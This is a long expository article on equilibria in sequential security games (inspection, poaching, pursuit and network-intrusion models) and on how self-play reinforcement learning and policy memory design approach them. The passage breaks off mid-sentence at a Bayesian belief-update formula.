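# Self-play deep reinforcement learning for finding equilibria in sequential security games

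## Sequential security games and what counts as solving one

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or inspections to cover everything worth protecting, and an attacker, who watches the defence and looks for gaps in it. Game theorists were studying such contests by the early 1960s, at first for arms control. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) cites a later use, placing police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport. A security game is sequential when it runs over several steps, so each side can react to what it has seen so far.

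*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) models a ranger and a poacher moving through the same area. The poacher sets snares, and the ranger follows footprints while trying to remove the snares and catch the poacher. *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) models police officers who must catch a fugitive on a road network before the fugitive reaches an exit. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023), a network operator sees only a stream of security alerts and must decide when to use one of a few defensive actions against an intruder who may not be there.

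Exact algorithms can solve small games of this kind. For larger ones, researchers train neural networks to play both sides and hope that the play settles near an equilibrium. Judging whether it has requires a precise definition of a solution.

### Rules, hidden moves and payoffs

In the poaching game, the ranger and the poacher move simultaneously, so neither knows the other's current choice. At each time step, each player moves up, down, left or right or stands still, and the poacher also chooses whether to place a snare. Each player sees only the opponent's footprints in the player's current cell. The probability that a snare goes off depends on how many animals live in its cell. The ranger earns reward for removing snares and for catching the poacher, and loses reward when a snare catches an animal. The game ends when the ranger has found the poacher and every snare, or when time runs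 out.

Models differ considerably in what each player can see. Zhuang and colleagues let the user choose whether the police see the fugitive's position, whether the fugitive sees theirs, both or neither. Officers who cannot communicate during the chase must each decide alone. The police win by capturing the fugitive or by lasting until a time limit, when they can block all the exits. Hammar and Stadler deliberately give the intruder more information than the operator. Their intruder sees everything, including the operator's past actions, so a defence that works in the model does not depend on the intruder lacking information.

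All three models are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. This is a fairly strong simplification. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) drops it for network defence because attacker and defender value the same outcome differently. The zero-sum assumption makes the worst case easy to define, because the attacker who does best for itself also does the most harm to the defender.

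### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action for whatever the player has seen so far. Game theorists call it pure if it always picks one action with certainty and mixed if it randomises. A best response is the policy that does best against one given, fixed opponent policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. If $J(\pi_D,\pi_A)$ is the defender's expected total reward in a zero-sum game when the defender plays $\pi_D$ and the attacker plays $\pi_A$, the equilibrium pair satisfies

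$$J(\pi_D,\pi_A^*)\;\le\;J(\pi_D^*,\pi_A^*)\;\le\;J(\pi_D^*,\pi_A)\qquad\text{for all }\pi_D,\pi_A.$$

The left inequality means that the defender cannot do better by switching strategies, and the right one means that the attacker cannot hurt the defender more by switching. The number in the middle is the value of the game. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value.

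Security equilibria nearly always involve chance. Suppose a guard has time to visit one of two doors each night and always visits the left one. An attacker who has watched for a week will use the right one. Any other fixed schedule has the same weakness, because the attacker's best response is a policy computed against that schedule. If the guard tosses a coin each night, the attacker can't predict tonight's choice from the previous week's visits.

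The reason to deploy an equilibrium policy is that the right-hand inequality guarantees that no attacker, even one who knows the policy, can push the defender below the value. The same guarantee holds in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the defender commits first and the attacker responds. With zero-sum payoffs, the two solutions coincide.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a longer series of events, such as suspicious seismic tremors under a test-ban treaty. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell the problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The version used below has three periods and two inspections. The attacker may strike once, in any period, or never. It gains 1 if it strikes when the inspector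 is absent, loses 1 if it strikes when the inspector is present, and gets 0 if it never strikes. The game is zero-sum. In each period both sides choose simultaneously, knowing which past periods had an inspection.

The solution starts from the end of the game. If the inspector has no inspections left and at least one period remains, the attacker can strike without risk and gains 1. If the inspector has at least as many inspections as there are periods left, it can inspect every time, so the attacker does best not to strike and gets 0.

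Now take the position with two periods and one inspection left. The entries are the attacker's gains:

| | Attacker strikes | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector holds back | 1 | 0 |

The top-right entry is 1 because an inspector who inspects now has no inspection left for the last period. If the inspector inspects with probability $p$, striking is worth $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ to the attacker and waiting is worth $p$. The inspector minimizes the larger of these values by making them equal. Setting $1-2p=p$ gives $p=1/3$, and the attacker gets 1/3 either way.

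At the start, with three periods and two inspections, the table changes in one entry:

| | Attacker strikes | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1/3 |
| Inspector holds back | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker waits, inspecting leads to the position just solved, which is worth 1/3 to the attacker, and not inspecting leaves two inspections for two periods, which is worth 0. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when $1-2p=p/3$, so $p=3/7$ and the whole game is worth 1/7 to the attacker. Making the inspector indifferent in the same way gives the attacker's equilibrium policy, which is to strike in the first period with probability 1/7 and, if the inspector used an inspection then, to strike in the second with probability 1/3. If the inspector uses both inspections in the first two periods, an attacker that has not yet struck does so in the third.

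These numbers agree with the general solution. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proved formulas for a wider family of games that contains Dresher's as a special case. For $n$ periods, $m$ inspections and the payoffs above they reduce to

$$s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i},\qquad p=\frac{s(n-1,m-1)}{s(n,m)},\qquad V=\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{s(n,m)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of inspecting now and $V$ the value to the attacker. Here $s(3,2)=1+3+3=7$ and $s(2,1)=1+2=3$, which gives 3/7 and 1/7 at the start. One step later $s(1,0)=1$ gives 1/3 and 1/3. Ferguson and Melolidakis use a different scale, on which the inspector earns 1 for a catch, 0 for a miss and one half if the smuggler never tries. Their formula also gives inspection probabilities of 3/7 and 1/3.

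In this game, the inspector loses nothing by failing to notice a strike in a period it skipped. Once the attacker has struck successfully, the inspector's actions no longer affect the outcome, so it can always play as if the strike were still to come. Von Stengel showed that the same holds when the attacker may strike several times, provided the penalty for a caught strike stays in proportion to the reward for a successful one.

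### Measuring how far a policy is from equilibrium

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains over what equilibrium play would allow it. For a defender policy it is

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_D)=\max_{\pi_A}u_A(\pi_D,\pi_A)-V,$$

where $u_A$ is the attacker's expected payoff. It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for anything worse.

Suppose an inspector chooses two of the three periods uniformly at random, so that it inspects in the first period with probability 2/3. The attacker's best response is to wait and attack in the third period only if the inspector has already used both inspections. This happens with probability 1/3, so the attacker's expected payoff is 1/3, more than double the equilibrium value of 1/7. The exploitability is $1/3-1/7=4/21$, or about 0.19. The equilibrium inspector also randomises over the three pairs, but unevenly. It inspects in the first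 two periods with probability 1/7, in the first and third with probability 2/7, and in the last two with probability 4/7. It favours later inspections because using both early leaves the attacker a safe period at the end.

It matters that the opponent in this calculation is a best response. A naive attacker who always strikes in the first period averages −1/3 against the hat-drawing inspector and 1/7 against the equilibrium inspector, so a tournament with such attackers would rank the two inspectors in the wrong order. The example also illustrates the fairest objection to equilibrium as a goal, which is that an equilibrium policy isn't designed to take advantage of a careless opponent. A defender with good evidence that its attackers are careless might reasonably choose a different goal. The case for equilibrium is strongest when the attacker can study the defence over time, as poachers and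 intruders often can.

Published exploitability figures do not all use the same convention. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measure a pair of policies by

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big),$$

with $J$ the first player's expected payoff. The value of the game cancels out, so one can compute this without knowing the value, and the result is the average of the two players' separate exploitabilities. Lanier and colleagues instead take the larger of the two players' gains from deviating. If the hat-drawing inspector faces an equilibrium attacker, the averaged measure is 2/21 and the larger-gain measure is 4/21. Zhuang and colleagues score the police by their worst-case payoff, which on the same scale would be −1/3 for the hat and −1/7 for the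 equilibrium inspector. The two inspectors come out in the same order each time, but one cannot compare numbers from different papers without checking which formula lies behind them.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program improves a policy through trial and error, without being told which actions are right. At each step, the learner takes an action in its current state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. It tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

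This describes a single player in a fixed environment, but a game has two players. A fixed opponent can be treated as part of the environment. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) note that in network defence, once the attacker's policy is fixed, the defender faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's random choices are another source of randomness. Training against a fixed opponent therefore produces an approximate best response.

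Many methods use Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing on from there. Against the hat-drawing inspector, striking at the start has a Q-value of $-2/3+1/3=-1/3$. Waiting leads with probability 2/3 to the position with two periods and one inspection left. An inspection there has probability 1/2, so striking is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1/2. Otherwise, the attacker reaches a position worth 0, where striking is hopeless. Waiting at the start therefore has a Q-value of $2/3\times1/2=1/3$. An attacker who always takes the action with the higher Q-value plays a best response to this inspector.

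A learner does not know the inspector's probabilities and estimates Q-values from play. After each step it compares its current estimate for the action it took with a better-informed one, the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the next state, and shifts the first towards the second. In the inspection game a table with a handful of rows can hold the estimates. In the poaching game no table could, so Wang and colleagues use a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters $\theta$ that takes in a description of the state and puts out a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the average of

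$$\Big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\tilde\theta}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2$$

over stored past moves. Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\tilde\theta$ an older copy of the parameters, which the program refreshes now and then so that the target does not shift at every step. The network takes the ranger's situation as a stack of nineteen maps, among them the footprints found so far, the ranger's own tracks, the chance that a snare succeeds in each cell, and the time. The hope is that the network gives sensible values in situations it has never met because they resemble ones it has.

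Wang and colleagues tested how good such a best response is. On a 3 by 3 grid with four time steps, they could compute the exact best response to a poacher following a fixed random-walk rule, and a refined version of the Q-network came very close to it. On larger grids, where they had no exact answer, the refined network beat every hand-written patrol rule they tried.

Picking the action with the highest Q-value yields a pure policy, which is all one needs against a fixed opponent but is a poor thing to deploy in a security game. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem. The network puts out action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ directly, and training moves $\theta$ in the direction

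$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big],$$

which makes an action more likely in proportion to how well it tends to turn out. Suppose the attacker strikes in the first period with probability $x$ and plays well afterwards. Against the hat its expected gain is $-x/3+(1-x)/3$, which falls as $x$ rises, so the gradient pushes $x$ towards 0 and the attacker learns to wait.

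Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as training in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. In security games the two roles differ, so in practice the defender network trains against an attacker network that is also learning. In the simplest form, each network trains against the other's current policy, and the two can fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose two periods and one inspection remain. If the inspector always inspects at once, the attacker learns to wait. The inspector then learns to hold its inspection back, the attacker learns to strike at once, and the inspector returns to inspecting at once, which restarts the cycle. Each player responds correctly to the other, but neither settles on the equilibrium probability of 1/3. Policy gradient learners can represent that probability, yet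 Rudolph and colleagues note that under plain self-play they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

### Why exact methods run out of memory

Exact methods avoid the cycling problem. Linear programming solves a zero-sum game by choosing the defender's probabilities to maximize a guaranteed payoff $v$, with one constraint for each attacker plan requiring that the defender earn at least $v$ against it. In a sequential game, a complete plan must specify an action for every situation that could arise, so the number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the game. The usual remedy is the sequence form, which has one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves instead of one for each complete plan. Von Stengel arrived at it through variations on the inspection game.

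Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead plays the game against itself repeatedly. For each action at every information set, it adds up the regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the policy in use. An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, in effect one for each distinct history the player might have seen. Actions with large regret become more likely in later rounds. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the policies used converges to a Nash equilibrium.

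CFR is hard to beat on games small enough for it to handle. The 3 by 3 poaching game has about 45 million nodes in its game tree. In a day of computing, CFR ran 3,500 iterations and produced ranger policies worth 1.01 and 1.05 on two maps against a perfect best-responding poacher. The best neural policies that Wang and colleagues trained in the same time reached 0.85 and 0.86. When they enlarged the grid to 5 by 5 and the game to 25 time steps, it had more than $10^{20}$ information sets and more than $10^{50}$ game states. Storing a single eight-byte number for each information set would take 800 million terabytes, and CFR needs more than one number for each. Computing an exact best response also became impossible, so the ranger's scores on the larger grids are measured against poacher networks trained to approximate one. Exact measurement is currently possible for mid-sized games. Rudolph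 and colleagues compute exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for board and dice games with 6 to 27 million information sets.

Zhuang and colleagues write that a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but also that solving urban pursuit games is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The two statements are compatible because the second is about the size of the street map and time limit that define the game, not the size of its tree. The tree is enormous by comparison, and a polynomial-time algorithm doesn't help if the tree does not fit in memory.

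Lanier and colleagues point out that payoffs in network defence exist only as the output of a simulator, so an exact solver has no tree or matrix to work with until someone has spent the computing time to run the simulations. Size can also be a problem for neural methods. Lanier and Vorobeychik report that on a network of 20,000 devices, some of the learning methods they compared ran out of memory and others became orders of magnitude slower.

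The inspection game would stay small even with many more than three periods, because only the number of periods left and the number of inspections left affect what either side should do next. With thirty periods and ten inspections, there are about 30 million different inspection schedules, each a different history, but the solution needs at most a few hundred positions. A ranger can't reduce the past to two counts, because every footprint passed so far, including its place and direction, may bear on where the poacher is now.

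## Deciding what the policy must remember

A policy network can only react to what its input contains, so the designer has to choose the input before training starts. The whole history is always enough, but it gets longer at every step, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. A shorter input takes less computing and is easier to learn from. It doesn't weaken play if it is a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for optimal play. The two counts in the inspection game are one example. The designer of a ranger network has no summary that short, and has to accept either some loss in playing strength or a network that takes more computing.

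### When the current state is enough

Some games require no memory at all. The clearest case is a Markov game in which both players see the full state. In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and on the actions the players choose there. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *R2PS*, use one to model a team of pursuers chasing an evader over a street graph, where the state is the list of everyone's positions. If $V^*(s)$ is the value of the game from state $s$, then

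$$V^*(s)=\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu,\,b\sim\nu}\big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two sides' action probabilities at $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to how the players reached $s$. Each state is therefore a small simultaneous game, like the two tables for the inspection game, and its solution depends on $s$ alone.

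In the pursuit game, Lu and colleagues can compute such a solution directly. Their algorithm fills in a table with the number of steps within which the pursuers can force a capture from each combination of positions. The pursuers always make the move whose worst-case entry is smallest. This guarantees a capture within the number of steps in the table, even if the evader sees each of their moves before choosing its own. The pursuers need to know only everyone's current position, so their policy doesn't have to remember earlier ones.

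Training can produce a history-dependent policy even in a game that doesn't need one. According to *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier self-play algorithms for fully observed Markov games output a nested mixture of many policies from different stages of training, whose storage grows with the length of the run. The paper's algorithm outputs a single policy that depends only on the state and the time step. Its storage is proportional to the number of combinations of state, time step and action pair.

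The argument fails when either player cannot see the full state. Lu and colleagues also study pursuers who can see the evader only within a fixed distance. These pursuers no longer know which entry of the table applies, so their policy has to depend on everything they have observed since the start. Lu and colleagues condense this history into the set of places where the evader could be.

Even a player who sees the full state may need to remember the history. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, study a chase in which the police track the fugitive by GPS and so always know the full state, while the fugitive knows only where the officers started. The fugitive has to guess where the officers are now, and a sensible guess depends on the route it has taken, because the officers have been reacting to that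 route. Two fugitives who reach the same junction by different roads may therefore make different guesses and have different plans. Because the officers gain from knowing the route, Xue and colleagues give the police's network the fugitive's entire path.

### An inspector that knows only the period

The inspection game is small enough to calculate exactly how much worse a policy does when it lacks an input it needs. In the second period, the right inspection probability is 1/3 if the inspector inspected in the first period and 1 if it did not. A network whose only input is the period number must output the same probability, $b$, in both cases. Let $a$ be its first-period probability. In the third period, the network should always inspect, and the rules prevent it from doing so if it has no inspections left.

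The attacker still sees past inspections. Striking at once is worth $1-2a$ to it, and waiting is worth

$$a\max(1-2b,\;b)+(1-a)\max(1-2b,\;0).$$

The term with $a$ covers an inspector that has already used one inspection. The attacker can strike in the second period, which is worth $1-2b$, or wait until the third and strike safely if the inspector has used its other inspection, which is worth $b$. The term with $1-a$ covers an inspector that still has both inspections. A second-period strike is again worth $1-2b$, but waiting is worth nothing because the inspector is certain to inspect in the third period.

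Raising $b$ towards 1/2 makes the second-period strike less attractive but also makes the inspector more likely to run out early. As long as $a$ is below 2/3, the benefit outweighs the harm, so the best choice is $b=1/2$ and waiting is worth $a/2$. If $a$ is 2/3 or more, the attacker can get at least 1/3 by waiting, so the inspector has no reason to set $a$ that high. Setting $1-2a=a/2$ gives $a=0.4$, and the attacker gets 1/5.

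An inspector whose only input is the period number therefore concedes at least 1/5 where 1/7 is possible. Its exploitability is 2/35, or about 0.057, and training cannot reduce it. The compromise probability of 1/2 is too high after an early inspection and too low after none. In 30 per cent of games, the inspector skips the first two periods and finishes with an inspection unused. If the network also receives the number of inspections left, it can output 1/3 after an early inspection and 1 after none, which holds the attacker to 1/7.

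### Randomising once or at every step

The inspector can also get back to 1/7 without the extra input by drawing a whole schedule before the game starts, with equilibrium probabilities of 1/7 for periods 1 and 2, 2/7 for periods 1 and 3, and 4/7 for periods 2 and 3. Each schedule depends only on the period number, as the clock-only network does, but the mixture of the three does better than any clock-only network that randomises afresh in each period. The single draw links the second decision to the first, which separate draws cannot do unless the network receives some record of its earlier actions.

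A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random, while a behaviour strategy randomises separately at each decision. A policy network that outputs action probabilities at every step plays a behaviour strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) that the two are interchangeable for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets anything it has seen or done. For any mixed strategy of such a player, some behaviour strategy gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the opponent does. Von Stengel relies on this result to analyse the inspection game using only step-by-step probabilities.

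The schedule draw illustrates the conversion. The inspector is present in the first period with probability $1/7+2/7=3/7$. If it was present then, the chance that it is also present in the second period is $(1/7)/(3/7)=1/3$. If it was absent, it must have drawn periods 2 and 3, so the chance is 1. An inspector that remembers the first period can use these equilibrium probabilities directly.

An inspector that knows only the period number has imperfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem does not apply to it. This clock-only version of the game has no Nash equilibrium, so two networks training against each other would have nothing to converge to, however good the training method. If the inspector has to fix its probabilities first, it concedes 1/5. If the attacker has to fix its policy first, the inspector can reply with the best of the three schedules, which always holds the attacker to 1/7 or less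 because the mixture of them does so on average. If this zero-sum game had an equilibrium, the value would be the same whoever went first.

Drawing a plan in advance is practical with neural networks. Wang and colleagues train ranger networks that each play a deterministic policy, and the defender draws one of them at random. The draw provides some of the correlation between a player's own decisions that a single network would need memory to produce, but it can't replace what the player observes during play. A draw is enough for the inspector because it learns nothing about the attacker that could change its plan. A ranger who has to react to a footprint found ten steps earlier needs a record of it, whichever network the defender draws.

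### Counters and their limits

Perfect recall is sufficient for optimal play but not necessary. In a longer inspection game, an inspector with a counter has imperfect recall. If it has used one inspection in two periods, the counter doesn't record which period that was. The inspector loses nothing by this, because von Stengel's formula for the inspection probability depends only on the number of periods and inspections left. If the inspector follows the formula, the attacker can't profit from remembering the order either.

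A counter costs almost nothing to store or to process. The difficulty is that someone has to know that it is enough, and a small change in the rules can make it fail. It fails, for example, if the attacker may strike several times and the penalty for a caught strike does not stay in proportion to the reward. With two periods and one inspection left, the right inspection probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{2+f/r},$$

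where $r$ is the reward for the attacker's next successful strike and $f$ is the penalty if the inspector catches it. With $f=r$ this gives the familiar 1/3. If the penalty for the next strike were three times the reward, the answer would be 1/5. An inspector in a game where the ratio changes from one strike to the next would have to know how many strikes had already succeeded. It cannot see that, so it would have to estimate the number from the history.

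An optimal policy may also depend on history when an equally good policy does not. Von Stengel gives an example with three periods, one inspection and an attacker who may strike twice. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes in the first period with probability 5/12. If the first period passes without an inspection, it strikes in the second with probability 1/3, whether or not it struck in the first. But it does equally well by never striking in the second period if it struck in the first, and striking with probability 4/7 if it did not. From the inspector's side, the chance of a second-period strike is $7/12\times4/7=1/3$ either way. Two training runs with full-history networks could therefore produce quite different policies that are both optimal.

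### Why the attacker needs memory too

The attacker's input deserves as much care as the defender's, because the defender trains against the attacker and the designer often tests against it as well. The hat-drawing inspector is present in each period with probability 2/3. An attacker that knows only the period number loses 1/3 on average whenever it strikes, so its best response is never to strike. An attacker that sees past inspections gains 1/3. The best the attacker can do against three inspectors is as follows:

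| Inspector | Attacker that sees past inspections | Attacker that knows only the period |
|---|---|---|
| Draws two periods from a hat | 1/3 | 0 |
| Clock-only, 0.4 then 0.5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Equilibrium | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The worst inspector appears to be the best one when the attacker has no memory. A defender trained against this attacker would therefore have an incentive to move away from the equilibrium and towards the hat.

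*Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) describes a patrol game built around this kind of inference. A drone guards a cluster of targets on a 5 by 5 grid and must return to its base to recharge, leaving the targets exposed. The attacker sees the drone's position at every step but never its battery level. Each move uses one unit of charge, and each step at the base restores three, up to a full battery. An attacker that knows the starting charge can therefore work out the exact battery level by counting moves and steps at the base, but not from the drone's current position alone. The paper proposes comparing a memoryless attacker with one that has a learned memory, but the August 2026 version gives no results for this comparison.

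### Recent frames and remembered clues

When no short count is enough, a simple remedy is to give the network the last few observations instead of only the latest one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a network for the board game Go whose input is 17 layers the size of the board. Eight hold Black's stones over the last eight moves, eight hold White's, and one shows whose turn it is. Go players can see the whole board, but the ko rule forbids certain moves that would recreate an earlier position, so the current board alone does not determine which moves are legal.

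A fixed window works well when only recent events matter. In an inspection game with thirty periods and ten inspections, the right probability of inspecting depends on the total number of inspections made so far, but a window of eight periods would show only the recent ones. Widening the window solves this problem but makes the input larger, and a window as long as the game is the same as the full history.

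For a game played on a map, the designer can instead write each clue onto the map where the player found it. This is how Wang and colleagues built the input to their poaching networks. Its 19 grids divide up as follows:

- Eight grids record the poacher's footprints. There is one for each combination of four directions and of entering or leaving a cell.
- Eight more record the ranger's own footprints in the same way.
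- One marks the ranger's current cell.
- One gives the probability that a snare in each cell catches an animal.
- One holds the time step, scaled and repeated in every cell.

On the 7 by 7 map this comes to 931 numbers, and the total stays fixed throughout a game of up to 75 steps. The layout also suits a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole map and can therefore learn to recognize a trail anywhere on it. The ranger's own tracks let the policy distinguish a cell that was searched without finding anything from a cell the ranger has never visited.

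Wang and colleagues assume that players remember everything they have observed. If the grids accumulate footprints over the patrol, as that assumption suggests, they record where each footprint is and which way it points, but not when the ranger found it. A track found two steps ago then looks the same as one found forty steps ago, although the recent one is much better evidence of where the poacher is now. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot represent every defender strategy, but argue that little is lost in practice.

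Their evidence for this is good only for small maps. The near-match with the exact best response came from the 3 by 3 game, which lasts only four steps, so there is little order for the policy to forget. No such check exists for the 7 by 7 map, where the timing of clues should matter more. In one patrol on the larger map, the network did use tracks sensibly. The ranger followed footprints to the poacher and caught it, then patrolled the corner where the tracks suggested the poacher had entered and removed a snare there.

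More recent systems for large games with hidden information use the same approach. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trains a network for an online war game in which each player sees only the cells near its own territory and tries to find and capture the opponent's hidden base, the general. The network receives 38 grids that combine the current view with remembered facts, such as the location of the opponent's general once the player has seen it. Two further inputs hold the last 512 values of the opponent's total army and total land, which a public scoreboard displays. For example, growing land with a flat army suggests that the opponent is expanding.

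The resulting player won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in ten consecutive weekly rankings, so a player with hand-designed memory can be very strong. Part of the network also appears to combine the clues into an estimate of the hidden general's location. Straka and colleagues found that, between first contact and the general coming into view, one component's attention peaked on the correct 3 by 3 block of cells on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing. They did not train a version without the remembered facts or the scoreboard windows, so their contribution to the player's strength is unknown.

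### Learning what to remember

All of these inputs depend on a person deciding in advance which parts of the past matter. The alternative is to feed the network the full sequence of observations and let training find a useful summary. A recurrent network does this with a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common version. It calculates a candidate $\tilde h_t$ from the new observation and the old state, and blends the two:

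$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t.$$

The network also calculates the gate $z_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Where the gate is near 0, the old memory stays nearly unchanged, and where it is near 1, the new candidate replaces it. A recurrent network could in principle learn the inspector's counter by itself. The rule $h_t=h_{t-1}+o_t$, with $o_t=1$ for an inspection and 0 otherwise, counts inspections exactly. With $h_t=0.9\,h_{t-1}+o_t$ instead, older inspections fade, so $h_t$ can take similar values for an inspector that used two inspections long ago and one that used a single inspection recently.

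Xue and colleagues used a gated convolution to process the attacker's path in their road-network chase. They turn each junction into a list of numbers with node2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to nearby junctions. They line up the junctions on the attacker's path, pad the sequence to the maximum length, and pass it through two identical convolutional blocks. The output of one block, squeezed to between 0 and 1, gates the output of the other. The network then combines the result with the officers' current positions.

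With four officers on a hundred junctions there are $100^4$, or 100 million, joint positions, too many for a network to have one output for each. Xue and colleagues therefore give the network each legal move along with the summary of the state, and it returns one value for that move. The node2vec numbers made no obvious difference to learning on a 7 by 7 grid, but made it faster and steadier on a 15 by 15 grid.

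They also compared five ways of processing the path on the 7 by 7 grid: the gated convolution, a GRU, two kinds of graph network (which pass information between neighbouring junctions) and a plain network with no special structure for sequences. The defender earned the most with the gated convolution, which was also the fastest both at choosing moves and at updating its parameters.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attacker in the comparison moved uniformly at random. The experiment measured how well each network learns a best response to one fixed opponent, not how close the defender would come to an equilibrium. It may not even have tested memory. If the attacker picks each neighbouring junction with equal probability, its next move depends only on its current position, so the best response needs only the current positions and the time. The games also lasted only seven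 time steps. The result supports the gated convolution as a fast way to process a short sequence, but the ranking could well reverse against an attacker that plans its moves.

*Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tests a recurrent policy in a ten-round security game. The defender and attacker each choose between two targets in every round, and the attacker has a private type that determines what the targets are worth to it. Each round has four possible joint actions, so there are $4^9=262{,}144$ possible histories before the last round. The paper measures distance from equilibrium as the most that either player could gain by switching policy at any point in the game. A recurrent network trained by self-play had an average error of 15.18 on this measure. The paper's own method, which replaces the history with a belief about the attacker's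 type and also changes the training procedure, had an average error of 0.88.

Chen and colleagues describe recurrent networks as brittle in training and often unable to capture long-term dependence. But their results suggest that memory was only part of the problem. When they used the belief as input but left out the other parts of their method, the error rose to 101.2, well above the recurrent network's. The error measure also includes mistakes in situations that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, and better memory would not help a network that had hardly any practice in them.

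Most newer comparisons of memory architectures use tasks with a single learner and no opponent. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) replaced a GRU with either a transformer, which looks back over the stored sequence instead of maintaining a running summary, or a structured state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent network. Performance fell in every case, and training collapsed when both halves of the method used one of the newer memories. This is a reason not to assume that transformers, the standard choice for language, are also the best memory for a learning agent.

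Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, found that the memory may not need training. They froze the recurrent part of the network at random values and trained only the layers around it, which removed between 47 and 70 per cent of the trainable parameters, depending on the network. The random recurrence mixes past observations into the hidden state, and the trained layers learn to extract the relevant information. Frozen memories supported recall over hundreds of steps, and they performed as well as fully trained ones on most tasks and modestly worse on a few. Freezing may not work for every security game, however. The inspector has to count, and they cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed on counting tasks.

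The most direct evidence from large-scale self-play favours hand-designed inputs, for now because of the computation that learned memory requires. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which the identities of each player's 40 pieces are hidden from the opponent. The program beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws, and it receives information about past play only through hand-designed features. The paper also tested networks that learn across time, using either recurrence or attention over past positions. These gave much better results for the same computing budget in the separate network that guesses the identities of hidden pieces, but no such gain in the self-play training itself.

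The reasons were practical. Recurrent networks took longer to run, needed more memory, and were poorly suited to training only on the moves that seem to have mattered most, a shortcut that Sokota and colleagues rely on. A network that takes features as input can process those moves one at a time, whereas a recurrent network must also process the moves in between to rebuild its hidden state. Sokota and colleagues expect that learned memory could still perform better with enough computing power or a more efficient design.

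## Replacing the history with a belief about what is hidden

While a counter or a stack of maps records what a player has seen, a belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden part of the game, which the player computes from its history. A network operator could replace weeks of alert logs with one number, the probability that an intruder is inside right now. If that number is correct, and the intruder's behaviour depends only on the present situation, nothing else in the logs would help the operator decide what to do. In a game, however, the correct number depends on how the opponent plays.

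### Updating a belief

Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Let $b(s)$ be the current probability of hidden state $s$, and $\pi_A(a\mid s)$ the probability that the attacker takes action $a$ there. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the game then moves to $s'$, and $Z(o\mid s')$ the probability of observation $o$ in $s'$. The new belief is

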